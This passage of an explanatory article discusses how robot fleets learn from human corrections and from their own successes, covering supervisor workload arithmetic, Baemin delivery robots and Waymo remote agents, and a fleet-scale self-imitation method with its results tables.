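| 1 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 80.8% | 59.2% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 16 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 63.3% | 67.5% |

After training on corrections from a single robot, the charging and stool policies almost entirely stopped working. The paper suggests that the policies may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Corrections from more robots fixed this, but on the three harder tasks the benefit levelled off or reversed. The paper offers two possible explanations, people's limited capacity to monitor and correct a growing fleet and changes in the data, but the experiment does not separate them.

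If robots call for help, one person can supervise many of them. Suppose 20 robots work continuously on one-minute episodes, 1% of episodes need help and each call takes two minutes. The supervisor gets 12 calls an hour and is busy 40% of the time, so about four calls in ten come while the supervisor is helping another robot. With 45 robots, the supervisor would be busy nearly all the time and most calls would wait.

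Sharing a supervisor also makes the data less informative. Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning, for example, count stretches without a takeover as approved behavior. If nobody was watching, a mistake the robot did not detect may enter the dataset as normal work.

### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Commercial fleets already work this way. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, describes more than 20 robots that deliver groceries in the Gangnam district of Seoul. The 99.2% figure refers to distance, not journeys. It comes from the operator, Woowa Brothers, rather than a published study. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, also attributes it to the company.

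At 7,000 kilometres a month, the remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres. We can't tell from this how many deliveries needed help. If every trip were 2 kilometres, the figure would be the same whether a person helped for 16 metres of each trip or for the whole of one trip in 125. The figure also excludes the time a robot spends waiting at a kerb for an operator, because it measures only distance.

According to Lee, the company's remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one eighth of their initial level since February 2025, while the monthly distance has grown from 56 to over 7,000 kilometres. If deliveries grew roughly in proportion to distance, total interventions per month have risen about fifteenfold. Fleet growth can therefore outpace improvement and increase the supply of corrections, at least for a while. One operator now oversees more than 20 robots, compared with two or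 three at first, because the system assigns operators a task when a robot needs help instead of requiring them to watch constantly.

It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to learning from operators. Woowa Brothers trains its software on data from real streets and tests it on virtual roads, which cut outdoor testing time by 40%, according to 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*. The robots also update their maps during deliveries. In an August interview with 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, the head of the company's robotics laboratory described a new model with extra sensors and said the company was still struggling to reduce the last 1% of driving that needs people. Any of these changes could reduce interventions even if the software were never trained on operators' corrections.

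Official figures for robotaxis are even less informative. US Senator Markey's office says that in February 2026 he asked seven companies, among other questions, how often remote staff help their vehicles. None of them disclosed this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports newer data from California's regulator showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, but this count does not show how many rides needed help.

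Waymo reported having about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is 43 vehicles per agent and about 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty. These ratios roughly limit how much human attention each ride can get, but the agents could be busy all day or mostly idle. Waymo also says the agents advise the vehicles rather than control them, so much of their help would not count as a takeover and would produce no corrective actions to imitate.

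A low intervention rate is not always good. Gao and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished.

### Learning without new corrections

Yu and colleagues propose to stop relying on corrections once the policy is good enough. In what they call Collective Experience Learning, a fleet improves a shared policy using only actions that the robots performed themselves. People still reset the scenes and mark each episode as a success or failure. The training method works as follows:

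1. The system stores successful episodes from all the robots.
2. When an episode fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end.
3. It searches the successful episodes for the ten most similar stretches and extends each by a second in both directions.
4. It raises the priority of the action chunks in those stretches, so that the policy imitates them more often.

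If one robot jams a peg, the system looks for times when other robots were in a similar position and then succeeded. Like a value function, this method can use states that are only similar, so it doesn't require restoring the original state. It can't help in a situation from which no robot has ever succeeded, but an operator might be able to demonstrate a way out.

A chunk's priority w changes after each failure according to

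new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap

where the overlap is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch. New chunks start at 0.5. One full match raises this to 1.44, and a chunk that matches every failure approaches 8.3. A chunk that stops matching gradually loses its priority.

The paper also explains why imitating a robot's own successes can improve it. If J is the policy's probability of success, then

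gradient of J = J × average over successful episodes of [ sum of the gradients of log π(A | o) ]

Imitating the policy's own recent successes moves it in the direction given by the right-hand side, so one small step should raise J. In a simplified model with independent stages, the benefit of a successful example is proportional to the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore has four times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 10% of the time, which is why to concentrate on stages that fail often.

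In practice, with 16 robots packing phones, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2% when the policy imitated all successful chunks equally, but rose to 86.7% when the system used failures to choose which of those chunks to imitate. The mathematical result assumes fresh data from the current policy and a single small policy update, while the real system makes many updates and reuses older episodes.

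Fleet size mattered a great deal. Each robot again collected data for the same length of time:

| Robots packing phones | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, perhaps because a small fleet has too few successes that resemble its failures. The difference between 64 and 96 robots is only four successes in 120 attempts and could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. With the largest fleet for each of the five tasks, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

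The resulting policies also did better than six human operators on every task. When packing phones, the operators averaged 75%, and individual results ranged from 25% to 95%. Once a robot is more reliable than the people who supervise it, their takeovers are probably useful mainly in the few states it can't handle alone.

The results do not show that corrections are inferior to unassisted experience. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes in 660 robot-hours, about eleven times the deployment data of *Learning while Deploying*. The version of RECAP that Yu and colleagues used for comparison reached 75.0% at packing phones, but it trained on only 1,436 episodes. Another method combined reinforcement learning with human corrections and reached 85.0% with about 40 episodes on a single robot. That is close to what 16 robots achieved without corrections, so corrections may be better for a small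 fleet.

The method also starts from a policy that people had already corrected extensively. For packing phones, the earlier takeover data consisted of 978 episodes, with people in control 58.4% of the time. If each episode lasted about two minutes, people had controlled the robot for around 19 hours before the training without corrections began.

It also doesn't remove the need for people afterwards. The fleet finished 24 episodes a minute, and each needed a label and a reset. If these took a person 30 seconds per episode, the run would have kept about 12 people constantly busy. In a packing plant, a conveyor might bring the next box and make most resets unnecessary, but a person or an automatic check would still have to decide whether each phone was packed correctly.
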